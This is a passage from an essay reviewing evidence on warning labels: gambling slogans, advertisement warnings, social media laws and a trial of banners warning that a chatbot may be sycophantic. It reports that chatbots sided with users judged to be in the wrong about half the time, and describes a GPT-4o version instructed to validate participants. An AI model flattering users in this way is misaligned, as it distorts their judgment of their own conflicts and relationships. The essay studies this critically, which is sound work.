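Dana sees the banner repeatedly, which helps, but it gives her nothing to count. A monthly note might give her a count, for example that she had described eleven disagreements with other people and the chatbot had sided with her in ten. That would at least help her see a pattern across evenings that had each felt comforting. Unlike a drinking guideline, the note would have no agreed limit, because nobody knows how much agreement is too much, and she may have been right in some of the ten.

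### Warnings that turn into trust

A warning's effect can also change over time. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed people in Israel advertisements that praised a product, with or without a warning about its side effects. Some participants judged or ordered the product for the near future. Others faced a delay, either two weeks between the advertisement and the decision or, for cigarettes, three months between the order and the delivery.

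| Product | People | Measure | No delay: with warning / without | Delay: with warning / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 71 | Packs ordered | 0.75 / 3.00 | 5.16 / 0.87 |
| Artificial sweetener | 74 | Packages ordered | 0.33 / 5.50 | 2.92 / 0.80 |
| Hair-loss drug | 76 | Appeal, out of 7 | 3.17 / 4.29 | 4.94 / 3.35 |

The warning put people off when there was no delay, but made the product more attractive when there was one. Steinhart and colleagues explain this with construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in terms of their gist and lose the details. On this account, people lose the detail that the drug can cause weight gain but keep the impression that the advertisement gave both sides and so seems honest. Two weeks after seeing the hair-loss advertisement, people rated the version with the warning as more trustworthy (4.88 out of 7, compared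 with 3.35), although they had seen no difference at first. Memories of the sweetener advertisement also became more general, with recollections such as "I saw a warning" making up 21% of what women recalled within minutes and 63% after some days.

The groups had fewer than 25 people each, and several of the differences were barely significant. Cigarette orders also varied so much that a few large orders could have produced the high average. So the size of the backfire is very uncertain, and a larger experiment might not show it at all. Still, the backfire contradicted the predictions of most of the 23 marketing professors who looked at the cigarette advertisement. They expected opinions of the product to get worse over time.

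Dana's banner shares a screen with replies that make the chatbot look good, much as the warnings shared a page with praise. A few weeks later, she may remember only that the company was candid about its product's faults, and trust the chatbot more for it. That is less likely if the banner appears in every conversation and she still reads it. The risk is greater for a notice that appears only once, when a user signs up. Yet the button experiments support warning users around then, before they have built up safe experience. Showing the warning at sign-up and again when a user begins to describe a quarrel might solve this problem. A trial would have to question users weeks later to find out, because a warning that later increases trust would look like a success on the first day.

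## Gambling messages that tell people to watch their own enjoyment

The timing of a warning would matter less if Dana could tell for herself when the chatbot was harming her. Some safety messages assume people can do this, and ask them to watch how they feel and stop when the activity no longer feels good. British gambling companies used this idea in their best-known slogan, "When the fun stops, stop". *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, reports that the slogan appeared in 40% of the country's gambling adverts.

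### What the slogan assumes

The slogan can protect a gambler only if three things are true:

1. Gambling stops being fun before it does serious damage.
2. The gambler notices the change.
3. The gambler is still able to stop.

A similar rule works fairly well for running on a sore knee, because pain often comes before serious injury, but roulette is different. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37, so the player loses on average 1/37 of each stake, or about 2.7%. The table shows the effect on someone who always bets £1 on red.

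| Number of bets | Average loss | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £2.70 | 36% |
| 1,000 | £27 | 19% |
| 10,000 | £270 | 0.3% |

After an evening of 100 bets, more than a third of players have won money, and few of the others have lost more than £20. They have good reason to feel that the evening went well, but that feeling is almost useless for predicting the result of the next 10,000 bets, after which nearly everyone has lost money. At £20 a bet, the average loss by then is £5,400.

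The second and third assumptions also look doubtful. *Lower-risk gambling guidelines* (2022) describes a survey experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, ran with 2,034 frequent gamblers. Before seeing any message, 73% of those classed as problem gamblers from their answers were already trying to spend less. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but 84% of problem gamblers still spent more than 1% of their household income on gambling each month, the limit in Canada's guidelines. In the lowest-risk group, 53% exceeded the same limit and only 16% were trying to spend less. Many in this group may have had nothing to notice, because people can exceed the limit without being harmed. Still, discomfort seems to be common mainly among people who already find it hard to stop.

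Critics also complain that the slogan presents gambling as fun and makes individuals responsible for keeping it fun (Rintoul, 2022, *Can slogans prevent gambling harm?*).

### Betting with the slogan on the screen

Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in three experiments with real money. In the first, 500 people each considered nine 10p bets on the FA Cup final, at a bookmaker's odds, and could place each bet or keep the money. They placed 41.3% of the bets when the slogan was on the screen and 37.8% when it was not, a difference of about a third of a bet per person.

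The industry objected that the slogan had appeared without its usual logos, that the stakes were too small and that people were not gambling with their own money. The researchers then ran two larger experiments with current versions of the slogan from an industry website. Participants earned a £3 bonus for another task and could keep it or gamble any amount of it. The table also includes a later experiment on a different slogan, "Take time to think".

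| Game | People | Money | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football bets | 500 | Nine bets of 10p | "When the fun stops, stop" or nothing | No reduction |
| Roulette | 1,500 | £3 | The slogan in yellow, in black and white, or nothing | No reduction, one sign of an increase |
| Football betting site | 1,000 | £3 | The slogan in yellow or nothing | No reduction |
| Roulette | 1,500 | £5 | "Take time to think" in the background, the same plus a pop-up, or nothing | Little or no effect |

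In the two £3 experiments, the preregistered analysis asked whether people gambled at all, whether those who gambled bet everything, and what proportion the rest bet. None of these fell reliably. The one statistically clear effect went the wrong way, because people in the roulette game bet a larger proportion of their money when they saw the slogan. (A press release from the University of Warwick describes the effect as people being slightly more likely to bet everything.)

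That increase may well be a fluke. The roulette experiment compared two versions of the slogan with no slogan on three measures, and the football site compared one version on the same three, which makes nine comparisons. If the slogan did nothing and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be roughly:

$$1-0.95^{9}\approx 0.37$$

The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the measures are related. But the strongest effect in each of the three experiments was towards more gambling, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. So the slogan does not seem to reduce betting while people play, and might slightly increase it.

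Someone with a £3 bonus at a roulette wheel may have fun from beginning to end, and can bet every penny without disobeying the slogan. A defender of the slogan could therefore say that the experiments never tested it properly, but would then have to accept that it offers no protection while people are enjoying themselves. Some of those people may take it as permission to continue.

The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, later replaced the slogan with "Take Time To Think", which it said followed extensive customer research. The new slogan relies on people's judgment rather than their enjoyment, but still leaves them to decide whether anything is wrong. In the experiment with £5, described in Medical Xpress' *'Take Time to Think' gambling warning found to have no impact* (2023), one group had to close a pop-up with the slogan before they could keep playing. They spent about as long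 on each bet as people who did not see the slogan, and made a similar number of spins.

Slowing the game seems to work better than asking people to slow down. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an experiment in which 1,002 experienced online gamblers played roulette at normal or reduced speed. Those who played the slower game gambled less money, even though they played for longer.

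### Facts that contradict the feeling

A message can also tell gamblers something they miss because they are enjoying themselves. Around 2019, a gambling executive told a British parliamentary committee that 99% of the customers on the company's sites would lose. Researchers have since turned this into a warning, "99% of gamblers lose in the long run".

Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *99% of Gamblers Lose in the Long Run*, asked 4,025 British online gamblers to rate ten messages about losing money. They rated how much each message made them want to gamble less, how relevant it was to them and to people experiencing harm, and whether it challenged them to try to win. The 99% message did best overall. On average, participants did not take the messages as a challenge, but those at higher risk were more likely to. Participants thought the messages were most relevant to gamblers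 experiencing harm, which may be another case of the third-person effect.

The study measured opinions rather than betting. All ten messages were about losing money, so the study shows which wording of that fact people prefer, but not whether facts work better than appeals to feeling.

Labels showing what a game costs to play provide better evidence that facts can change betting. A label can give either the share of stakes that the game pays out or the share that the operator keeps. *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* (Newall, Walasek and colleagues, 2022) reports that 66.5% of gamblers understood a label stating that the game keeps 10% of the money bet, compared with 45.6% for one stating that it pays out 90%. About a third of those who read the second label thought the game would give a prize nine times out of ten. In another experiment, more than 2,400 experienced American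 gamblers could keep a small sum or play an online slot machine with it. Those who read how much the game keeps were less likely to start betting and to continue than those who read how much it pays out. This result does not show how the more effective label compares with a slogan about fun.

The BIT experiment did compare a slogan with other kinds of message, and its results favour the industry. One group read a short text based on "Take time to think", which described people across the country pausing and using safer gambling tools. Another read guidelines adapted from Canada's, which advise people to gamble no more than 1% of household income, on no more than four days a month, and to avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. A third read warnings like those on cigarette packs, such as "Gambling can become an addiction". The table shows how many in each group wanted to cut down.

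| What people saw | Less money | Less time | Fewer types of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 46% | 38% |
| "Take time to think" text | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Guidelines | 59% | 52% | 46% |
| Tobacco-style warnings | 57% | 51% | 48% |

The industry's text did at least as well as the others on every measure, and clearly better than the tobacco-style warnings on the measure of time. This is evidence that a stark fact doesn't always work better than a gentle slogan. But the text included more than the slogan, such as a suggestion that others were already cutting down, and the experiment recorded only intentions. In the roulette game, "Take time to think" hardly changed what people did.

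People who read the guidelines were more likely to be confident that they knew how to change the amount they spent (71%, compared with 64% of those who read the industry's text). Like the count of drinks on the Whitehorse labels, a limit of 1% of income gives people something to check that doesn't depend on their mood.

Asking people to reflect on their own gambling seems to add little to their intentions to protect themselves. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock betting site with one of three messages or none. A message that presented safety tools as normal for everyone, with a comparison to a rollercoaster, helped raise the share who intended to take protective steps from 21.1% to 24.5%. Adding a prompt to reflect on one's gambling made no significant difference. The new messages also did not significantly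 outperform one from a real operator's website that explained what help was available. The researchers regard the effect on intentions as an upper bound on any effect on behaviour.

Showing people a record of their own behavior may be more promising. Statements of people's own gambling activity reduced gambling in a simulation with more than 5,000 participants, according to BIT's *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis Report* (2026).

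### Interruptions during play

A message that interrupts the game is more likely to reach a gambler than a slogan in the background. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students in which 83% could recall a pop-up message, compared with 15.6% for a static one. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* that operators use pop-ups to prevent excessive gambling and correct mistaken beliefs about it.

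Some evidence favours asking gamblers about themselves. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" affected gamblers' thoughts and later play more than purely informative messages did. That question is about time, which a gambler can check, rather than whether they are still having fun, so the finding may not contradict the case against messages that rely on people's feelings.

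*Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, a randomised trial with online gamblers, found no differences in gambling at the end of the session between people who saw self-appraisal pop-ups, informative pop-ups or neither. At follow-up, the self-appraisal group spent less time gambling than the control group, but only among people who bet on sports and horses. That subgroup result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

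Pop-ups can also help people keep to a decision they made earlier. In one experiment, gamblers were more likely to keep to a spending limit if they got a pop-up notice when they reached it. The Norwegian operator Norsk Tipping made customers take a break after an hour of continuous play and randomly varied the length of the break. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* reports that 15-minute breaks led people to stay away disproportionately longer afterwards than breaks of 90 seconds or five minutes. Neither method requires gamblers to notice that they have stopped enjoying themselves.

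### Who writes the message

Gambling companies have a reason to prefer weak warnings, since they lose money when customers stop. One way to see whether this affects what they do is to look at a warning they have to provide. British rules require online casinos to make information about the cost of a game "easily available", without defining the phrase. Newall, Walasek and colleagues examined 363 online roulette games from 26 operators:

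- 357 gave the share of stakes paid out, and none gave the share the operator keeps, which people understand better.
- Players had to click 1.28 times on average to leave the game and find the figure.
- In a sample of ten games, the page with the figure had 2,078 words on average.
- 95.5% of the statements were in the smallest type on the page.

Some operators may have bought their games from the same few suppliers, so this is not evidence of 26 separate decisions to hide the figure, though players are no better informed either way.

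Companies' own safety adverts may even encourage gambling. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, in *Not always as advertised*, measured the urge to gamble in 2,741 people before and after a 30-second advert. Compared with adverts for products such as coffee and furniture, operators' safer gambling adverts increased the urge, as did ordinary adverts for betting offers. Adverts from the charity GambleAware in which people described their own experience of harm reduced it. The operators' adverts used the same colours and branding as their ordinary ones, which may be the reason. A comic campaign by the same charity about regretting bets made no difference, so an independent author is no guarantee of success. (GambleAware was itself funded by voluntary donations from the industry.)

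In 2023, Australia replaced its industry slogan with seven independently designed, rotating messages, such as "Chances are you're about to lose". Experts and gamblers helped develop them, and a rating study narrowed ten candidates to seven. No trial seems to have measured their effect on betting. In the study of ten messages about losing, British gamblers gave the lowest ratings to five already in use, including Australian ones. The study compared these only with other factual warnings, so the new Australian messages may still be better than the slogan they replaced.

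Britain planned a similar change but had apparently not completed it by late 2026. In 2025 the government chose its Office for Health Improvement and Disparities to lead work on preventing gambling harm, and independently designed messages were due from 2026. The office was to commission prevention services from April 2026, funded by a compulsory levy on operators (GambleAware's *Behaviour change legacy report*). But the University of Leeds' *Gambling Harm Prevention* still says the health department "could consider" the messages that Leeds researchers have tested. Two of these messages have reached the public through "Odds Are: They Win", a campaign that 30 local authorities have used, mainly around the 2026 World Cup.

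In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) called for a comprehensive ban on gambling adverts. Bjoerck's *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* (2026) reports that the government rejected the ban in November but agreed to look for a way to close a gap in ministers' powers over online adverts. That gap could also matter if ministers want to make new messages compulsory online. In the week of the rejection, industry bodies ran their own campaign for the tenth year. Customers set 281,000 deposit limits during the previous campaign, according to *Safer Gambling Week Returns For Its Tenth Year* (2026), but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of those limits they would have set anyway.

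### What a single session cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, but a public slogan might work over years by making it more normal to set a limit or easier to tell a friend about a debt. An experiment with £3 and a roulette wheel would miss both effects. These effects matter because around four in ten of the people most in need of support don't seek any, according to research that Bokobza and colleagues cite.

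GambleAware's campaign against stigma, which ran from April 2023 to May 2025, aimed at this kind of change. Its slogan was "Let's Open Up About Gambling", and Ipsos evaluated it independently (Focus Gaming News' *Report finds steep rise in safer gambling awareness in the UK*). GambleAware's marketing director said it had helped thousands of people seek support (SBC News (2026)), but this is the charity's own claim, and a national campaign leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Repetition may also make some messages more convincing. In *‘Gambling products are designed to be addictive’* (2026), people rated messages criticising the industry more favourably when they saw them later in the series.

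These possibilities are a good reason not to judge every campaign by one session of roulette. They are a weaker defence of "When the fun stops, stop", because it tells people what to do while gambling and doesn't tell them where to find help. Years of repeating it could also do harm by teaching people that gambling is safe as long as it is fun. Researchers could find out more by introducing different messages in different regions and comparing deposit limits, losses and helpline calls over several years.

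### "Take a break if this stops feeling healthy"

A chatbot company could similarly advise Dana to take a break if using the chatbot stops feeling healthy. On the evening of the quarrel, the conversation feels healthy throughout, so this advice gives her no reason to take a break.

Suppose that on another evening the chatbot suggests that Dana owes her sister an apology. She feels criticised and a little ashamed, and the conversation no longer feels healthy. If she follows the advice to stop at that point, she closes the app just as it has become useful. A gambler's enjoyment may fade too late, but heavy losses do eventually hurt. With a flattering chatbot, Dana's feelings can mislead her, because she enjoys the flattery that harms her judgment and feels bad when the chatbot corrects her.

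The advice would make more sense for someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning and feels wretched the next day. That person's discomfort is a sign of the problem, and the message might encourage them to act on it. The advice could therefore help with some kinds of overuse, but not with flattery.

The gambling research suggests other messages that Dana could receive. Nobody seems to have tested these versions.

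| What the message relies on | Gambling | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's feeling | When the fun stops, stop. | Take a break if this stops feeling healthy. |
| A fact the feeling hides | 99% of gamblers lose in the long run. | When forum readers had judged people to be in the wrong, chatbots still took their side about half the time. |
| A decision made beforehand | You have reached the limit you set. | You planned to ring your sister by Sunday. |

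The fact about chatbots comes from the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Dana could decide that it doesn't apply to her, since chatbots did not side with the other half, and she could assume that hers would have told her if she were wrong. The reminder about Sunday can work whatever she thinks of the chatbot's reply, but only if she made the plan before the chatbot told her that she had nothing to apologise for.

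## Warnings on social media

Social media companies already give users advice similar to "take a break when it stops feeling healthy." TikTok, for example, prompts people to pause after they have scrolled for a long time. Four American states have passed laws requiring a different kind of message, which names a harm to mental health.

These labels are the closest precedent for Dana's banner. Like a chatbot, social media is free, habitual and mostly enjoyable, and researchers disagree about whether it harms the average user. By contrast, nobody seriously disputed that smoking causes cancer when Canada put pictures on cigarette packs.

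### Warning about a harm that is still in dispute

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for labels that would "regularly remind parents and adolescents that social media has not been proved safe". Sternlicht (2024), in *Some child psychologists say U.S. surgeon general's call for social media warning*, reports the proposal and the argument it started among psychologists. Murthy pointed to research linking heavy use to depression and poor body image, and to evidence that tobacco labels had changed behaviour. Ratnam (2026), in *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front in Battle*, reports that he also cited a survey on Latino youth in which 76% of respondents said they would limit or monitor their children's use if the Surgeon General issued a warning. Part of his case therefore depends on parents stepping in, and Dana has nobody to do that for her.

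Supporters of labels often say that teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media have twice the risk of poor mental health. Heavy use could cause that pattern, but so could depression. Suppose that 200 teenagers in a group of 1,000 are depressed for reasons unrelated to their phones. They go out less, so half of them spend more than three hours a day on social media, compared with 29% of the other 800. The rates of depression among heavy users and among everyone else are then:

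$$\frac{100}{100+232}\approx 30\%\qquad\frac{100}{100+568}\approx 15\%$$

Heavy users could be twice as likely to be depressed even if social media had harmed none of them, because teenagers who already feel low may scroll more. Most studies can't rule this out because they measured use and mood at the same time, as Palo Alto University's *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* points out. A 2019 study that Murthy cited did adjust for earlier mental health problems, which makes this explanation less likely, but a teenager can start to feel low and scroll more before anyone records a problem.

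Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told Sternlicht that there was no good evidence for Murthy's claims and called the alarm a "moral panic". KFF Health News' *A Possible Downside to Limits on Teens’ Access to Social Media* reports that C. Everett Koop, an earlier surgeon general, raised a similar alarm about video games in 1982 and later admitted that he had no scientific grounds for it. If an official has to withdraw one warning, people may doubt the next.

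Those who favour labels reply that waiting for proof also carries risks, particularly when companies hold much of the data. Minnesota's lawyers make this argument in *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July in a lawsuit over the state's label. They concede that studies have not definitively proved that social media causes the harm, but they cite Project Mercury, a 2019 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, although one of its researchers had concluded that the study showed a causal effect. Meta has said that the method was flawed. That criticism has some merit, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better.

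Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, agreed with Murthy that officials can't wait for perfect information, but warned that a badly made label could do more harm than good. I think the evidence supports a label saying that social media is linked to harm, but not one telling every teenager that it will make them ill.

### What young people thought of the labels

The best evidence for these labels is an experiment that Anna Grummon and her colleagues published in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026. Grummon also co-wrote the review of sugary drink warnings. The experiment included 1,012 Americans, about half of them aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 29. According to Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use*, participants saw 15 messages in random order on a mock Instagram page and rated how much each one discouraged them from wanting to use social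 media and increased their awareness of the harms.

Twelve of the messages were warnings, two on each of six topics: addiction, body image, sleep, depression and anxiety, mental health in general, and the lack of proof that social media is safe for young people. Some were blunt, such as "Using social media causes sleep problems." The thirteenth message was the label that California has written into law. The fourteenth suggested a break from scrolling and resembled TikTok's prompt, and the last was a control message about seat belts.

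HealthDay's *Social Media Warnings Could Discourage Use Among Teens Young Adults* (2026) gives the differences in ratings:

| Comparison | Discourages use | Increases awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings and break message, against seat belts | 0.32 to 0.62 higher | 0.19 to 0.63 higher |
| Health warnings, against break message | 0.16 to 0.30 higher, except addiction (0.07) | 0.21 to 0.44 higher |

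(These are average differential effects, not values of *d*, so they don't belong on the scale where 0.2 is small.)

Every health warning did better than the control on both questions, and nearly all did better than the break message at discouraging use. Teenagers and young adults responded similarly. California's label did about as well as the other health warnings, although it is longer and acknowledges that social media may have benefits.

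Warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general did best. Grummon guesses that people think "I can see that happening to my friends or to me", which would fit the idea that warnings work better when people can picture the harm. Most teenagers know someone who is anxious, but few people know of anyone harmed by a chatbot's flattery, so a sycophancy label would probably be less effective.

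But the researchers recorded only ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings reduce social media use, which the researchers say they still need to test. Thompson (2026), in *Can Warning Labels On Social Media Protect Teenagers?*, goes well beyond the data by calling the odds that a label would stop a teenager scrolling "pretty good".

The study's design may also make the warnings look more effective than they are. A message about seat belts is unlikely to discourage anyone from using Instagram, so almost any relevant message would do better. The break message is a harder test, and the warnings' advantage over it was about half as large. Each participant also rated all 15 messages, which may have exaggerated the differences. With cigarette packs, the advantage of pictures over text looked much bigger when people could compare the two than when separate groups each saw one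 kind.

Still, ratings like these are a sensible way to choose between drafts before paying for a trial. In 2020 Seth Noar and his colleagues reviewed a handful of studies that followed people exposed to anti-smoking campaigns, and found that such ratings predicted later intentions to quit and some actual quitting.

### What happened to the minutes

In 2023 TikTok introduced a reminder for teenagers, a default limit of 60 minutes a day that they could pass by entering a code. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. The figures became public in October 2024, when reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could read blacked-out passages in the state's lawsuit against the company. TikTok complained that the lawsuit took its documents out of context.

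In Grummon's experiment, the break message scored about 0.32 higher than the seat belt message for discouraging use. So young people thought a gentle reminder would have some effect on them, but TikTok's reminder, which also made them type in a code, had almost no effect. The two reminders differ, and neither names a harm. Health warnings got better ratings and might reduce use more, but no trial seems to have tested whether they do.

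Other ways of interrupting people have done better. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps. Over 12 weeks, those with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps, or about 16% less time. Like the gamblers who kept to a spending limit, they were acting on a decision they had made earlier. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use, so the result may not carry over to teenagers.

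David Grüning and his colleagues (2023) studied an app called one sec, which makes people wait briefly when they open a chosen app and then asks if they still want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users chose not to continue 36% of the time. They had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no control group. A follow-up experiment tested the app's features separately and found that the option to turn back accounted for most of the effect, while a written prompt to reflect had no clear effect.

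If that holds for mental health labels, a pop-up may work mainly by interrupting people, whatever its text. Regulators would then want to focus less on the wording and more on the pause and the exit button. But Dana needs to doubt one paragraph of the chatbot's reply, not leave the chatbot, and a pause alone gives her no reason to doubt it.

Meta settled with a group of states in August 2026. Thompson reports that the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to cut off under-18s after two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. The settlement doesn't include warning labels.

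### What the four states require

The laws differ most in how often people would see the label.

| State | Who sees it | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Everyone | Every time they open the platform, until they acknowledge the potential for harm or leave | In effect since July 1, 2026, but not enforced |
| California | Anyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be over 17 | On first use each day, for 10 seconds unless dismissed; after three hours and then hourly, for 30 seconds with no way to skip | Takes effect January 1, 2027; under challenge |
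| New York | Under-18s, on platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll | On first use of such a feature and periodically afterwards, with no way to skip | Signed December 2025; not yet in effect in mid-November; under challenge |
| Colorado | Under-18s | After an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and then every half-hour | Due January 1, 2026; blocked by a court |

The effective date for Minnesota's law comes from the statute itself, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Mental Health Warning Label* (2025), although some news reports in September 2026 described California's law as the first to take effect. Minnesota has held off enforcing its law while a court considers a challenge, according to MPR News' *Pop-up warnings on social media?* (2026). California's rules are in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025), and Saratoga Today's *New York Bill Mandating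 Warning Labels on Social Media Signed into Law* describes New York's.

Someone who opens an app 30 times a day would have to acknowledge Minnesota's label nearly 11,000 times a year. A Californian teenager who spends 4.8 hours a day on social media, the average given by the bill's sponsor, would see three labels if all that time went on one app. If the teenager split the time equally between two apps, they would see only one short label on each, because neither app would reach three hours.

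### Why people stop seeing a label

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. It is mostly useful, since nobody could attend to every notice as if it were new. People may read a pop-up warning the first time they see it. They press the button, nothing bad happens, and the feed appears. After a few dozen repetitions, they press the button as part of opening the app, before reading the text, so forcing them to acknowledge a warning does not ensure that they read it.

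Anthony Vance and his colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over a working week to measure people's attention to repeated computer security warnings. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and partly recovered overnight. It fell less when the researchers kept changing how the warnings looked. They then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

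On this evidence, a label shown once a day should hold attention better than one shown every time the app opens, because attention can recover overnight. Varying the label should also help, although variety only slows habituation, and people can learn to ignore a whole category of pop-ups. A label that appears after three hours of use also gives people new information about their own day, which a label at login does not.

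In February 2026 the Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* listed about 40 messages under eight headings, but gave no rule for rotating them. Several were specific and told people what to do, for example "This platform is designed to keep you scrolling. Setting a time limit can help." In June the department withdrew them all. Its replacement guidelines contain a single warning, which begins by naming the state as its author and then says that "some studies have shown" a link between "too much social media use" and symptoms such as anxiety and depression.

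The new label has the same weakness as the word "may" in Dana's banner, because readers can decide that their use is not too much. It also ends with the number of a suicide and crisis line, as the statute requires. The number could help someone in despair, but others may take it to mean the label is for people in much worse trouble.

Grummon's participants saw each message once, so their ratings reflect only their first reaction. She has noted that a warning on a cigarette pack stays on the product, while these social media laws mostly create pop-ups, and that researchers know less about how pop-ups change behaviour.

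### The free-speech lawsuits

The new Minnesota text is duller but probably easier to defend in court. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, TikTok and YouTube, has challenged all four laws under the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing private parties to voice its message. In January 2026 a spokeswoman told Ratnam that the group had no immediate plans to sue beyond Colorado, but it later sued Minnesota and California, and on November 13 it sued New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

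Courts do let governments require factual statements in commerce, such as calorie counts on menus. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a required disclosure gets lenient treatment if:

- it is purely factual and uncontroversial;
- it reasonably relates to a legitimate government interest;
- it does not unduly burden the business.

Minnesota argues that signing in to a platform is a commercial transaction because users trade their data and attention for access. It adds that its label describes only a correlation, which even industry researchers acknowledge. NetChoice counters in its complaint that the effect of social media on mental health is the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate", as quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). NetChoice (2026) also objects that the law bars platforms from adding a reply that makes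 the label less prominent.

The only clear result so far favours the industry. In November 2025 a federal judge in Colorado issued a preliminary injunction that stops the state from enforcing its law while the case continues. An appeal is under way. The Minnesota court had apparently not ruled by late 2026.

California's law may also be vulnerable because of the size of its warning label. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a San Francisco rule that would have put a warning on at least 20% of every advert for sugary drinks. The court found this unduly burdensome, partly because the city's own expert had said that a warning half that size would be enough. California's social media label fills at least 25% of the screen at first and 75% after three hours, though judges may think it matters that the label disappears again.

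These disputes push labels towards cautious wording. Thomas Robinson, who led the Stanford experiment with Grummon, said California's text was not the message the team would have designed and was "meant to stand up to legal scrutiny". A claim that social media "causes" sleep problems would be much harder to defend. The cautious wording of California's label did not seem to lower its ratings much, so the conflict between law and good design may be milder than it looks.

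A sycophancy label might be more likely to pass the *Zauderer* test if it described only what chatbots do. Researchers can count how often a chatbot sides with people others have judged to be in the wrong, but the effect on those people's relationships is still in dispute. The short version of Dana's banner describes only the chatbot's behavior. The longer version gives her a reason to care by mentioning harm to relationships and well-being, but it would draw the same objection as the labels on social media.

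## What happens when users are told a chatbot is sycophantic

The short version of Dana's banner may be easier to defend in court, but that matters little if it doesn't change her view of the quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both versions on 2,610 people who discussed conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. The banners made people think slightly less of the chatbot, but did not reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

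### The trial of Dana's banner

Participants read descriptions of ambiguous disputes, such as leaving someone out or meddling in other people's business, until they recognised one from their own experience. They then had an eight-turn conversation about it with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked. All four groups used this chatbot and differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat throughout.

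| Group | Banner |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| AI only | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Short sycophancy banner | "This chatbot is AI", then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" |
| Long sycophancy banner | The same, with a warning that such behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being" |

The AI-only banner is an identity disclosure, a notice only that the user is talking to an AI. It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, probably because people already knew this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that in a British experiment on political persuasion, 98 to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI even if they saw no label.

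The two sycophancy banners did change how people rated the chatbot. The table gives the differences from the control group as values of *d*.

| Perception | Short banner | Long banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (is it honest and well-meaning?) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (is it competent?) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | No reliable change | −0.14 |
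| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No reliable change | No reliable change |

All of these effects are below 0.2, the size researchers usually call small. They may also partly reflect participants giving the answer they thought the researchers expected. After eight turns under a notice that the chatbot agrees with them even when they are wrong, people can guess the expected answer when asked how objective it was.

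### What the intervals allow

A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a useful effect, so the next table gives the estimate for each influence outcome with its 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A successful warning would make people feel less sure that they were right (a negative number) and more willing to repair the relationship (a positive number).

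| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Short sycophancy banner | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Long sycophancy banner | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

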